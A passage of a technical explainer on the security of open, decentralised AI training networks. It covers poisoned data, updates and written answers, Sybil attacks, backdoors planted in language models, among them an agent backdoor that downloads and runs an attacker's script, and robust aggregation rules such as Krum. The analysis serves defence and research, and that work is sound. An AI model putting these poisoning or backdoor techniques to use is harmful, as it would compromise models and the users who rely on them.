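# Security and reliability of open, decentralised AI networks: poisoned contributions, verification and robot safety

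## What an open AI network is and how its members can harm it

An open AI network is a group of machines that build or run an AI model together over the internet. The machines belong to people who mostly do not know one another. Some members supply training data, others supply computing power or finished models, and many networks pay for these in cryptocurrency tokens. Usually, one company makes a large model in a data centre that it rents or owns, where it supervises all of the identical processors. The machines in an open network sit unsupervised in universities, offices and homes, and their owners may be careless, greedy or hostile.

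A network is permissionless if anyone can join without approval or proof of identity, and whitelisted if an operator chooses the members beforehand. Permissionless training is no longer limited to small experiments. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained this way. Many networks have contributors (sometimes called "miners"), who supply data, computation or models, and validators, who check or score those contributions.

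### What passes between the machines

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word of a text. To train the model, a machine runs some text through it, compares the predictions with the words that actually follow, and combines the errors into a single number, the loss. The machine then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

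The procedure runs in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines it with its own parameters and passes a new list, called activations, to the next layer. Once the last layer has produced the loss, a correction signal travels back through the layers, and the machine uses it to calculate how to change each layer's parameters.

When several contributors train the same model, each trains on its own share of the data and proposes an update, the change to the parameters that its training suggests (papers say "gradient" or "pseudo-gradient"). The network combines the updates by a rule of this form:

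$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for the update from contributor $k$, $w_k$ for the weight the network gives that contributor, and $\alpha$ for the step size. An update with weight zero does not change the model, so much of the defender's work is setting the weights.

### One round from start to finish

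*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds. The network runs on Bittensor, a blockchain (a public ledger that many parties keep jointly) whose protocol pays participants in tokens.

A formula assigns each contributor a portion of the training text based on the contributor's identity and the round number, and the validator can repeat the calculation to know who should have trained on what. Each contributor trains its copy of the model on that portion and on as much other text as its hardware can process in time. It then compresses the resulting update and uploads it to a cloud storage folder that everyone else can read. The validator ignores updates that arrive outside a short window at the end of the round.

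The validator checks contributions in two passes. The first takes little computation and covers many contributors. The validator looks for missing, late or malformed updates, and compares a few parameters from each contributor's copy of the model with its own to find machines that are out of sync. The second pass takes more computation and covers only five contributors per round. The validator applies each contributor's update to a copy of the model and measures how far the loss falls, once on the contributor's assigned text and once on random text. If the contributor really trained on the assigned text, the loss should fall further on that text.

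Only the updates from the 15 contributors with the best running scores are then used, all with equal weight. Each machine downloads these updates, adds them up and applies the result itself, without relying on a central server, so they all start the next round from the same model. The validator posts the scores on the blockchain, and the protocol pays out tokens based on them.

A network of this kind can have several validators, each of which deposits tokens as a stake and faces penalties for dishonest or faulty work. In the version that Lidin and colleagues ran, anyone could train, but every round depended on the list of 15. The validator with the largest stake alone supplied that list and the saved copies of the model from which newcomers start.

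### Two ways of dividing the work

In that network every contributor holds the whole model, which engineers call data parallelism. This is simple, but it excludes anyone whose processors cannot hold the model. Pipeline parallelism cuts the model into stages of one or more consecutive layers, and each contributor holds one stage. Contributors then have to send activations to each other over the internet at every step.

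*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run on this plan, in which 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model split into seven stages. A coordinating machine (called a "trainer", though it holds no part of the model) sends text to a worker in the first stage, collects the activations and forwards them to a worker in the next stage, repeating this until the last stage computes the loss. The correction signal returns by the same route. Each worker adjusts its own layers, and every 20 steps the workers within a stage average a twentieth of their parameters to keep their copies from drifting apart.

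The run that Avraham and colleagues call permissionless was much less open than the Bittensor one. A central service, the Authorizer, made every machine authenticate itself and could reject slow machines and altered copies of the software. Outsiders could serve only the middle stages, and only the operator's own machines computed the averages. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a "permissionless" network therefore needs to know which roles outsiders can fill.

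The choice between whole copies and stages matters for security. With whole copies, a defender can compare many updates to the same parameters and spot an odd one. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point out that a stage in a single pipeline receives one list of numbers from its predecessor and has nothing to compare it with. Even if the list is all zeros, no available algorithm lets the honest recipient establish that someone tampered with it. The recipient computes on the bad numbers and passes on the result. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, add that the error may become noticeable only several stages later, so that an honest machine is blamed.

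Some networks accept only text from outside contributors, who cannot change the model's parameters directly. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Outside contributors ran the current model on mathematics and programming problems and uploaded its written answers as files. A central orchestrator assigned the tasks, validators checked the files, and only a trusted cluster trained the model, using the files that passed. A contributor whose file failed was penalised and removed from the pool.

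### What members supply, and what a bad contribution does

Poisoning means supplying data, updates or text that make the trained model perform worse or misbehave. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input, so tests without the trigger don't reveal it. According to *Hail to the Thief* by Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), early attackers tried to lower a model's overall performance, and targeted, stealthier backdoors came later.

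Members of open networks can supply six things:

- Data. Bad examples teach the model false or unwanted associations, and every honest machine that trains on them spreads the damage.
- Updates. A bad update pushes the parameters in a harmful direction, or simply too far. A single update of excessive size can disrupt the combined model if it gets in even once, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge of their own design, which rescales updates for that reason.
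- Activations. A worker can pass on corrupted numbers. Random ones could keep the model from ever settling, according to *Go With The Flow* (2025), a study of training on unreliable machines.
- Written answers. The trained model picks up whatever habits the answers contain, including habits that have nothing to do with the problem.
- Finished models. The network receives the parameters with no view of how they came about, so a backdoor can arrive ready-made. Contributors to an earlier Bittensor network, Subnet 9, each trained whole language models, and those on the Swarm network submit drone controllers.
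- Served answers. After training, contributors may run the model for paying users. A dishonest one can substitute a smaller or altered model and keep the savings, and the user sees only the text that comes back.

### Five kinds of bad member

A faulty contributor can disrupt the network unintentionally when its machine crashes, loses its connection or works from an outdated copy of the model. Open networks have to treat such faults as routine; Avraham and colleagues counted 607 departures during their run.

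Lazy contributors try to get paid without doing the work. They may copy another contributor's update and post it as their own, or register twice and submit the same update under both names. If the network pays for written answers, they can cut the answers short or produce them with a cheaper model.

A reward-seeking contributor works, sometimes hard, but does so for the score. Jaghouar and colleagues used a formula to choose the problems because contributors could otherwise pick the easy ones. They also gave no credit for programs that pass only some of the tests, to avoid rewarding memorised test cases. Subnet 9 paid only the winner, which encouraged contributors to hoard models, according to *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), the technical primer for its successor. The same motive can also help. In the first half of the run by Lidin and colleagues, the loss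 fell faster than in a centrally controlled comparison run. They took this as a sign that contributors were processing more data than the standard script required or tuning their settings.

A saboteur wants the model to fail and does not much care how, which makes sabotage comparatively easy to detect. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the detector built by Dolatabadi and colleagues caught damaging attacks more often than weak ones.

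Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to work normally but also to contain a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), the attacker controlled one middle stage of the training pipeline, but not the data or the rest of the model. The finished model scored 80% on alignment (how far it kept to its safety training) without the trigger word and 6% with it. After a further round of safety training, the attack still worked in 60% of cases. Such attackers can look like honest members. Those in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) join every round and send their contributions to all their neighbours exactly as the protocol requires.

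Computer scientists call nearly all of these people and machines Byzantine, meaning that they may deviate from the protocol in any way, through malice or malfunction. The term excludes only reward-seekers who stay within the rules. Its breadth is useful in proofs because a defence against arbitrary behaviour doesn't depend on why participants misbehave. But a proof may not rule out every kind of harm. The theorem in *SENTINEL*, for instance, concerns whether training converges, and training can converge even when a participant has planted a backdoor.

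### A check that stops one kind and misses another

Networks that train on written answers usually reward an answer if it has the right format and the right final result. This works well against lazy contributors, since gibberish gets no reward. Blagoev and colleagues tested hostile contributions that reach the correct final result but also contain unwanted material. These answers get full reward. The training method then applies the same reward to every word of the answer, so it reinforces the unwanted material along with the correct parts.

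When one in four participants was malicious, a planted phrase appeared in almost all of the honest models' answers after about 40 training iterations. In a programming task, more than half of the honest models' solutions came to use a software library chosen by the attacker. The main experiments used small models of 1.5 billion parameters, but the authors report that the attack also succeeds on larger ones. The reward check worked as intended, since the results were correct, but it did not cover the rest of the text.

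### Why "fewer than half are malicious" promises little

Many defences assume that most participants are honest. The detector in *SENTINEL* assumes that fewer than half of the workers in each stage are malicious, and rules that take a median or a majority vote need a similar assumption. This assumption is less safe if one person can control many workers.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants. Suppose 20 honest people each run one machine in a network where registration is free. An attacker who registers 21 identities holds a majority of the network's 41 identities, though only one of the 21 people is dishonest. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that without a logically centralised authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well participants coordinate.

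Division into stages lowers the bar further. In a pipeline of seven stages with ten workers each, six workers make a majority of one stage and under 9% of the network. An attacker who could choose where to serve would need no more than that. (The Authorizer in Agora assigns stages itself, for the sake of throughput, which happens to make this harder.)

Networks respond by making identities expensive or by appointing an authority. Lidin and colleagues square the scores before payment, so one contributor with ten processors earns more than ten contributors with one processor each. Each sum includes only 15 contributors, and an attacker who wants eight of those places must keep eight updates near the top of the ranking. This ties influence to computing power, which a wealthy attacker can buy. Agora instead appoints an authority that can bar an entire identity, a sanction that is more effective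 the harder it is to get a new identity.

Even if most members really are honest, the median and similar rules may not keep their guarantees for models of this size. This is still an open question, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of training on scattered devices.

### Three separate questions

People who defend or sell open AI networks tend to conflate three questions: whether the computation was done as declared, whether the result is good, and whether it is safe in the intended use. A yes to any one of these does not guarantee a yes to the others.

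Lidin and colleagues distinguish between following the prescribed training steps and producing a good update. A contributor who trained on extra data would fail a check that they followed those steps exactly, although their update may be better for it. An honest contributor who trains exactly as told on poisoned text would pass the check but produce a bad model. A model that does well on average may also still hold a backdoor, and how much that matters depends on what the model is used for. If the model drafts text, a person would catch the hidden flaw while editing, but if its output goes straight to a drone's motors, nobody reviews it first. No check inside the network can determine how serious such a flaw will be, because contributors and validators do not know where a buyer will use the model.

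| Family of checks | Question it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Is the result good? | Harm that enters later, through updates or activations |
| Robust aggregation (combining updates so that a minority of bad ones cannot move the model far) | Is the result good? | Majorities made of false identities |
| Monitoring activations, filtering written answers | Is the result good? | Contributions that look normal |
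| Scoring updates by their effect on the loss | Is the result good? The comparison on assigned text also hints at whether the work was done | Behaviour that the test text does not bring out |
| Replay (repeating a claimed computation) and attestation (a processor's signed statement of which program it is running) | Was it done as declared? | Whether the data and instructions were sound |
| Checking served answers against the promised model | Was it done as declared? | Whether the promised model is any good |
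| Testing a robot controller in simulation | Is the result good? | Conditions that the tests leave out |
| Safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, for a stated use) and runtime monitor (a simpler system that overrides the controller at set limits) | Is it safe in the intended use? | Uses and hazards that the argument or the limits do not cover |

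## Screening training data for poison

A poisoned document pairs a trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants it to cause. Training on the document makes the model more likely to produce that behaviour after the trigger. If the trigger is rare, clean documents don't contain it, so training on them does little to undo the association. The model learns everything else from the clean documents, so its ordinary performance hardly changes. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model with the original on eight standard tests of language and reasoning, and found that no score differed by more than one percentage point.

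### Number of documents or share of the data

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens. (A token here is a word or part of a word, not a unit of cryptocurrency.) Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker could succeed with a fixed number of documents instead of a fixed share.

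The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, which the researchers could measure without further training. They measured it using perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

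The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. It succeeded at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same pattern held when the researchers planted a different behaviour, a switch from English to German, in a partly trained model. It also held in fine-tuning, the shorter stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, the language switch worked more than 80% of the time once the data included 50 to 90 poisoned examples. It made little difference whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

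A saboteur who wants to make the model worse in general faces different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how far perplexity on clean text rises when a share $\varepsilon$ of the training text is bad:

$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

$P$ is the perplexity of each model, and $C$ and $a$ are fitted numbers that vary with the model's size and the stage of training. If training responded smoothly to bad data, $a$ would be 2, and halving the share of bad data would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values are not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues offer a theory in which $a$ falls below 2 when rare examples have a lot of influence, though they solve it exactly only for a much simpler kind of model. Small shares of bad data then do more harm than a smooth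 response would predict. Adding clean text still dilutes this kind of damage, but it did almost nothing against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted.

### Where the figure of 250 stops applying

It is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same objection about data theft.

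Souly and colleagues also did not put their models through realistic safety training, but they ran a small simulation of it by training models with the language-switching backdoor on examples of correct behaviour. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A year later, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behaviour in models that also went through full later training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1% of the text. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from the attacker's server.

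One trigger, which can occur naturally in a user's request, made the largest agent issue the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. A rare trigger, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it, made the largest agent do so on 10.5% of prompts. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and they did as well as clean agents on tests of ability.

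These results are evidence against the view that later training will clean up a poisoned model, but they don't show that 250 documents are enough to cause harmful behaviour. The full dose of 0.1% was about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run, compared with 20% at the full dose. They did not try smaller doses with the natural trigger. Since all three models trained on the same amount of text, the experiment can't show whether the number of documents or their share mattered.

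Other studies found that later clean training can weaken poison. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model of 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while those of 709 million and 1.3 billion kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more affected. One possible reason is that the company bias needed no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning examples could act on it directly.

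A few hundred poisoned documents are a realistic threat if the behaviour they teach is simple and little clean training follows. There is strong evidence that hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents can teach a harmful behaviour that survives later training, but only limited evidence that a few thousand can.

### Reading a sample

Suppose a contributor supplies 1,000,000 documents, of which 250 are poisoned. An inspector reads $n$ of them at random and recognises a poisoned one with probability $r$. The chance of finding at least one is approximately

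$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{r\,n}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{250}$$

| Documents read | Inspector recognises every poisoned document | Inspector recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 22% |
| 100,000 | almost certain | 92% |

At a minute per document, reading 10,000 takes one person about four working weeks. The first column of results is also optimistic, because although gibberish stands out, a poisoned document can look like an ordinary technical note, and an inspector who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to stop at it. Finding one poisoned document justifies rejecting the whole batch, but it doesn't locate the other 249. A network therefore needs measures that take less labour before anyone starts reading.

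### Fixed datasets and hashes

The simplest measure is to have the operator choose the training data instead of the contributors. The operator publishes a dataset with a hash of each file, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Contributors can recompute the hashes with little computation and compare them with the published ones to detect any change made to the shared copy after publication.

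The operator has to publish the documents rather than just links to them. Whoever controls a linked address can change its contents after the curator has checked them, which is called a split-view attack. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), such an attack could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. Publishing hashes of the original contents would let downloaders detect the change.

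If a file was poisoned before it was hashed, every honest contributor trains on the same bad documents and every hash still matches. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training data of leading models is too vast to inspect in enough depth, whether by hand or with automated tools. A contributor may also ignore the dataset, so a separate check is needed to confirm that it trained on its assigned text. Clean data also does not prevent a backdoor from being introduced through the updates, as in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*.

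The greater drawback of a fixed dataset is that the network loses most proprietary data. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that high-quality proprietary data improves models, but its owners rarely agree to publish it.

### Records of origin

A network can record where each document came from, who submitted it and when. Once somebody finds a poisoned document, the network can use these records to find everything else from the same source and check it for poison, though the records alone cannot detect poison. The survey *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places this tracking alongside data cleaning, before training begins, and lists it among the problems that need more research.

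A network can also use records to treat sources differently. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. A website's reputation is not enough if visitors can add text to its pages. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. They propose filtering comments separately, giving less weight to pages that accept posts without a login, and comparing copies of a page over time to flag new text from users.

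In a permissionless network, contributors usually write the record of where their data came from. They can invent a source, or truthfully name a respectable site on which they posted the poison themselves. Even an accurate record doesn't settle who is to blame. Zingg and colleagues point out that a developer's data may contain poison that an outsider planted before the developer collected it, and the same can happen to an honest contributor. Excluding the batch is therefore easier to justify than confiscating the contributor's deposit. Maintaining the records takes modest resources, mostly storage and bookkeeping, but the network also loses any useful text it discards because nobody can vouch for it.

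### A limit per source

Capping how much text any one contributor or website may supply works well against sabotage, because the damage depends on the share of bad text. The cap would have to be extremely tight to work against backdoors. A source limited to 0.01% of 260 billion tokens can still supply 26 million, about 60 times the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. The network would need more than 600,000 sources to keep each one below 420,000 tokens. It should count tokens as well as documents because, as Anthropic notes, an attacker who can get one web page into the data can make that page bigger.

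False identities weaken the cap further. Suppose the 250 poisoned documents arrive under 25 names, ten in each name's batch of 40,000. An inspector who reads 1% of every batch, and recognises any poison they read, has roughly a 10% chance of catching any given name. On average, they will expose two or three names and leave about 225 poisoned documents in the data. The chance of catching at least one name is still 92%, so a network should respond to a single find by searching all recent batches, not just by closing that account. The cap also discards good data from large honest sources.

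### Deduplication and filters

Most developers already remove duplicates and low-quality text before training. Graf and colleagues tested in a simulation how well this cleaning stops poison. They replaced real comments on crawled web pages with planted ones, then ran the pages through the public tools behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses then kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

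Together the three filters stopped about 94.5% of the pages with planted comments, but also about 93% of the pages with their original comments. The filters discard poor pages in bulk, and a poisoned page is only slightly more likely to be discarded than a clean one.

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attempt to poison a random web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data, counting all stages, including whether the page accepts comments. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. A malicious contributor to an open network has an easier task, since it submits text directly and can run any public filter on that text beforehand. Keeping a filter's details private makes this harder, but contributors must then trust a check that they can't examine.

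Hu and colleagues wrote their most effective poison as ordinary prose, which leaves few signs for a filter to detect, and they conclude that filters would need to find nearly every poisoned document. False alarms are also a problem. A hypothetical detector that finds 90% of the 250 poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would flag about 10,200 documents. Reading them would still take someone four weeks, but they would include 225 poisoned documents, compared with two or three in a random sample of the same size.

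Some developers also have a language model rewrite the training text, which requires running the model over the entire dataset. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived. Even with better detectors, filtering won't stop every attack. Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned a response to a particular prompt although neither the prompt nor the response appeared anywhere in the training text.

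### Testing the finished model for triggers

Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor, so the network needs tests designed to find one. Some methods try to reconstruct the trigger, either by generating candidate inputs or by looking for suspicious parts of the model and working out what activates them. Others train a classifier to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones by their internals. According to Zingg and colleagues, detectors have proved effective both with and without access to the parameters, but they often miss poisoning that needs no trigger, such as a constant bias. Theorists have shown that an attacker can, in principle, plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the model, so a negative result makes a backdoor less likely but doesn't rule one out.

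Other defences act on requests to the model or on the model itself. An operator can scan incoming requests for unusual text, but real requests are also full of unusual text, which causes false alarms. Rewording each request may break a trigger, unless the trigger depends on meaning that the rewording preserves. Further training on clean examples helped in Souly and colleagues' simulation but failed in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

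The network has to repeat such tests for every version it releases. If a test finds a fault, the dependable remedy is to train the model again, which is expensive. Zingg and colleagues report that quick repairs are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault. A network that has kept dated records and saved copies of the model can restart training from a copy made before the bad batch arrived.

### Fixed data and private data

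How many of these defences a network can use depends on who holds the data.

| Defence | Operator publishes fixed data | Contributors hand over their data | Contributors keep their data private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Confirm that everyone has the same copy | Pin down what each contributor submitted | Tie a contributor to a file that nobody else can read |
| Records of origin | Operator compiles them once | Contributor supplies them, validators can spot-check | Contributor's word only |
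| Limit per source | By website or author | By identity, weak if identities are cheap | Only by limiting the weight of each update |
| Filters and reading | Once, before training | For every new batch | Only if the contributor does it |
| Tests of the finished model | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because attackers must commit to their documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. A network with a fixed dataset gets the full benefit, because its operator can spend months inspecting it and apply detection methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poison. If a network accepts new batches throughout training, attackers can watch which ones get through and adjust the next. Holding submissions for some weeks before using them would restore part of the defender's advantage.

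When contributors keep their training data private, the network can do almost no screening. Validators see only an update or a finished model, so they have to rely on checking updates and testing the resulting model. Networks that collect finished drone controllers have the same problem because they cannot examine the flights or demonstrations used to train them.

Fixed data is therefore the safer choice where public text is good enough for the task, provided the network also checks that contributors use it. In Lidin and colleagues' training run on Bittensor, the validator had access to the assigned text, but contributors also trained the model on extra text they chose themselves, which nobody had screened.

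## Combining model updates from strangers

A network without access to its contributors' data must still combine their updates into a single change to the model. The obvious method is to average them. With seven contributors, each update has a weight of one seventh, but averaging does not limit the size of the numbers a contributor can send.

In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved how little protection this gives. Let contributor $i$ send the update $\Delta_i$, a list with one number for each parameter. The network computes $\sum w_i \Delta_i$, where the weights $w_i$ are fixed and none is zero. If the last of the $n$ contributors wants the result to be some other list $U$, it only has to send

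$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{w_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i \Delta_i\right)$$

The honest updates cancel out and $U$ remains. One hostile member in a thousand therefore has as much power as one in seven, though it has to send larger numbers. It must know the other updates to produce exactly $U$, but even without knowing them it can send numbers large enough to outweigh them.

Robust aggregation replaces averaging with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Most of the research comes from federated learning, in which a server combines updates from members, such as hospitals, that keep their data to themselves. The same rules suit open networks in which every contributor holds the whole model. Dolatabadi and colleagues note that they do not suit training split by layers, because contributors then pass activations on without combining them.

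### Four rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the network sorts the $n$ proposed values and takes the middle one:

$$m_j = \text{median}(\Delta_{1,j}, \ldots, \Delta_{n,j})$$

If fewer than half of the members are hostile, the middle value always lies within the range of the honest values, however extreme the hostile ones are. The network has to sort $n$ numbers for every parameter, which is more work than adding them but easy to divide among machines.

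The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. The network discards the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest values and averages the rest:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} \Delta_{(i),j}$$

Here $\Delta_{(i),j}$ is the $i$-th smallest value proposed for parameter $j$. The rule tolerates up to $k$ hostile members, where $k$ must be less than half of $n$. It takes about as much computation as the median, but the operator has to choose $k$ in advance.

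Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed and which takes its name from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire, compares whole updates. They first considered choosing the update closest to all the others. Two colluding members can defeat that rule, because one can send an extreme update that drags the centre of the group towards the other's. Krum therefore counts only near neighbours. If $f$ is the number of hostile members that the operator expects, the score of member $i$ is

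$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, and the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (its norm, the square root of the sum of squares). The network adopts the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

The original proof requires $n > 2f+2$, so a network needs five members to withstand one hostile member and seven to withstand two. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) makes a small change to the procedure that raises the tolerable share of hostile members to just under half. It also covers Multi-Krum, which averages several of the lowest-scoring updates instead of using one.

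Krum takes the most computation of the four rules. It compares every pair of updates across every parameter, which takes time proportional to $n^2(d + \log n)$ for $n$ members and $d$ parameters. Twenty members make 190 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. Plain Krum also wastes work, since members may compute twenty updates of which the network uses only one.

A norm limit shrinks any update longer than a threshold $\tau$ before averaging:

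$$\Delta_i' = \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

This takes one pass through each update, and large open networks use similar methods. The one that trained Covenant-72B, for example, scales updates by their median norm. However small the share of hostile members, a norm limit does not guarantee a sound result. The combined contribution of $f$ hostile members to the average has a length of at most $f\tau/n$, but it can point in any direction.

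### One parameter, seven members

Suppose five honest members propose 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for one parameter. Their mean, 1.04, is the desired result. Two hostile members then join, and either both send −20 or both send 0.8.

| Rule | Hostile pair sends −20 | Hostile pair sends 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −4.97 | 0.97 |
| Norm limit of 1.2, then mean | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
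| Trimmed mean, two from each end | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Krum, expecting two hostile members | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When both hostile values are −20, the plain mean reverses the direction of the change. The norm limit turns each −20 into −1.2, so the average change keeps its direction but loses more than half of the progress. The trimmed mean discards both hostile values and the two highest honest values, 1.1 and 1.2, leaving 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0.

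Krum scores each member by its distances to its three nearest neighbours. The two members at 1.0 score 0.02 each, the lowest of the seven. The hostile members are identical, so each has one neighbour at distance zero, but its other two nearest neighbours are honest members more than 20 away. Each hostile member therefore scores about 878.

When the pair sends 0.8, all five rules give a plausible answer, but trimming no longer helps. The trimmed mean is 0.967, slightly further from 1.04 than the plain mean of 0.971. An error of 0.07 hardly matters in one round, but the pair can repeat it in every round. Suppose the model reaches the point where the honest updates average zero, with the same spread as before, and the hostile pair stays just below the lowest of them. The trimmed mean is then about −0.07, so the network moves the parameter away from the value that the honest members agree on.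 The parameter keeps moving until the honest updates average roughly 0.07 in the opposite direction, and training then converges on the wrong value.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) illustrates this weakness with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two hostile ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so using the median reverses the update's direction even though the hostile values are obvious outliers. It also proves that, under certain conditions, Krum can select a hostile update that lies close to the honest ones but points the wrong way.

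Both failures depend on noise, the random differences between honest updates caused by training on different samples. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only if the noise is small compared with the true gradient, the update computed from all the data. With seven members, two of them hostile, a typical honest update must deviate from the true gradient by less than 14% of the gradient's length. The five honest values above meet this condition, at about 10%. But near the end of training, the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains, so the guarantee eventually stops holding. Honest members can postpone this by computing each update from more text.

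### Honest members with different data

Computing each update from more text reduces noise, but it does not remove disagreement between honest members whose data differ. A hospital that treats children and one that treats the elderly will propose different changes to a diagnostic model even if each trains on every record it has. The combining rule then has to distinguish an honest member with unusual data from a hostile one, using only the updates.

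Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out how much this costs. They measure disagreement with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. If $H$ is the set of honest members, $\nabla L_i$ the gradient of member $i$ and $\nabla L_H$ the average honest gradient, then at every setting $\theta$ of the parameters

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H(\theta) \rVert^2$$

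The left side is the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. $G$ limits how much they can disagree when that mean is zero, meaning that their combined update would leave the model unchanged. $B$ limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the mean gets larger.

Earlier theory put the breaking point at half: below that share of hostile members, some rule could give a useful guarantee. Allouah and colleagues proved that when data differ the share must satisfy

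$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

and that even then the remaining error is at least

$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is the gap between the final model's loss on the honest members' data and the lowest loss any model could reach on it. The number $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises around its minimum. The bound grows with the number of hostile members and with the square of $G$, so doubling the disagreement quadruples the minimum error. No rule can guarantee a smaller error on every dataset that fits these conditions, however long the training lasts.

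The middle factor is the one that a network can influence by limiting who joins. For 20 members it takes these values:

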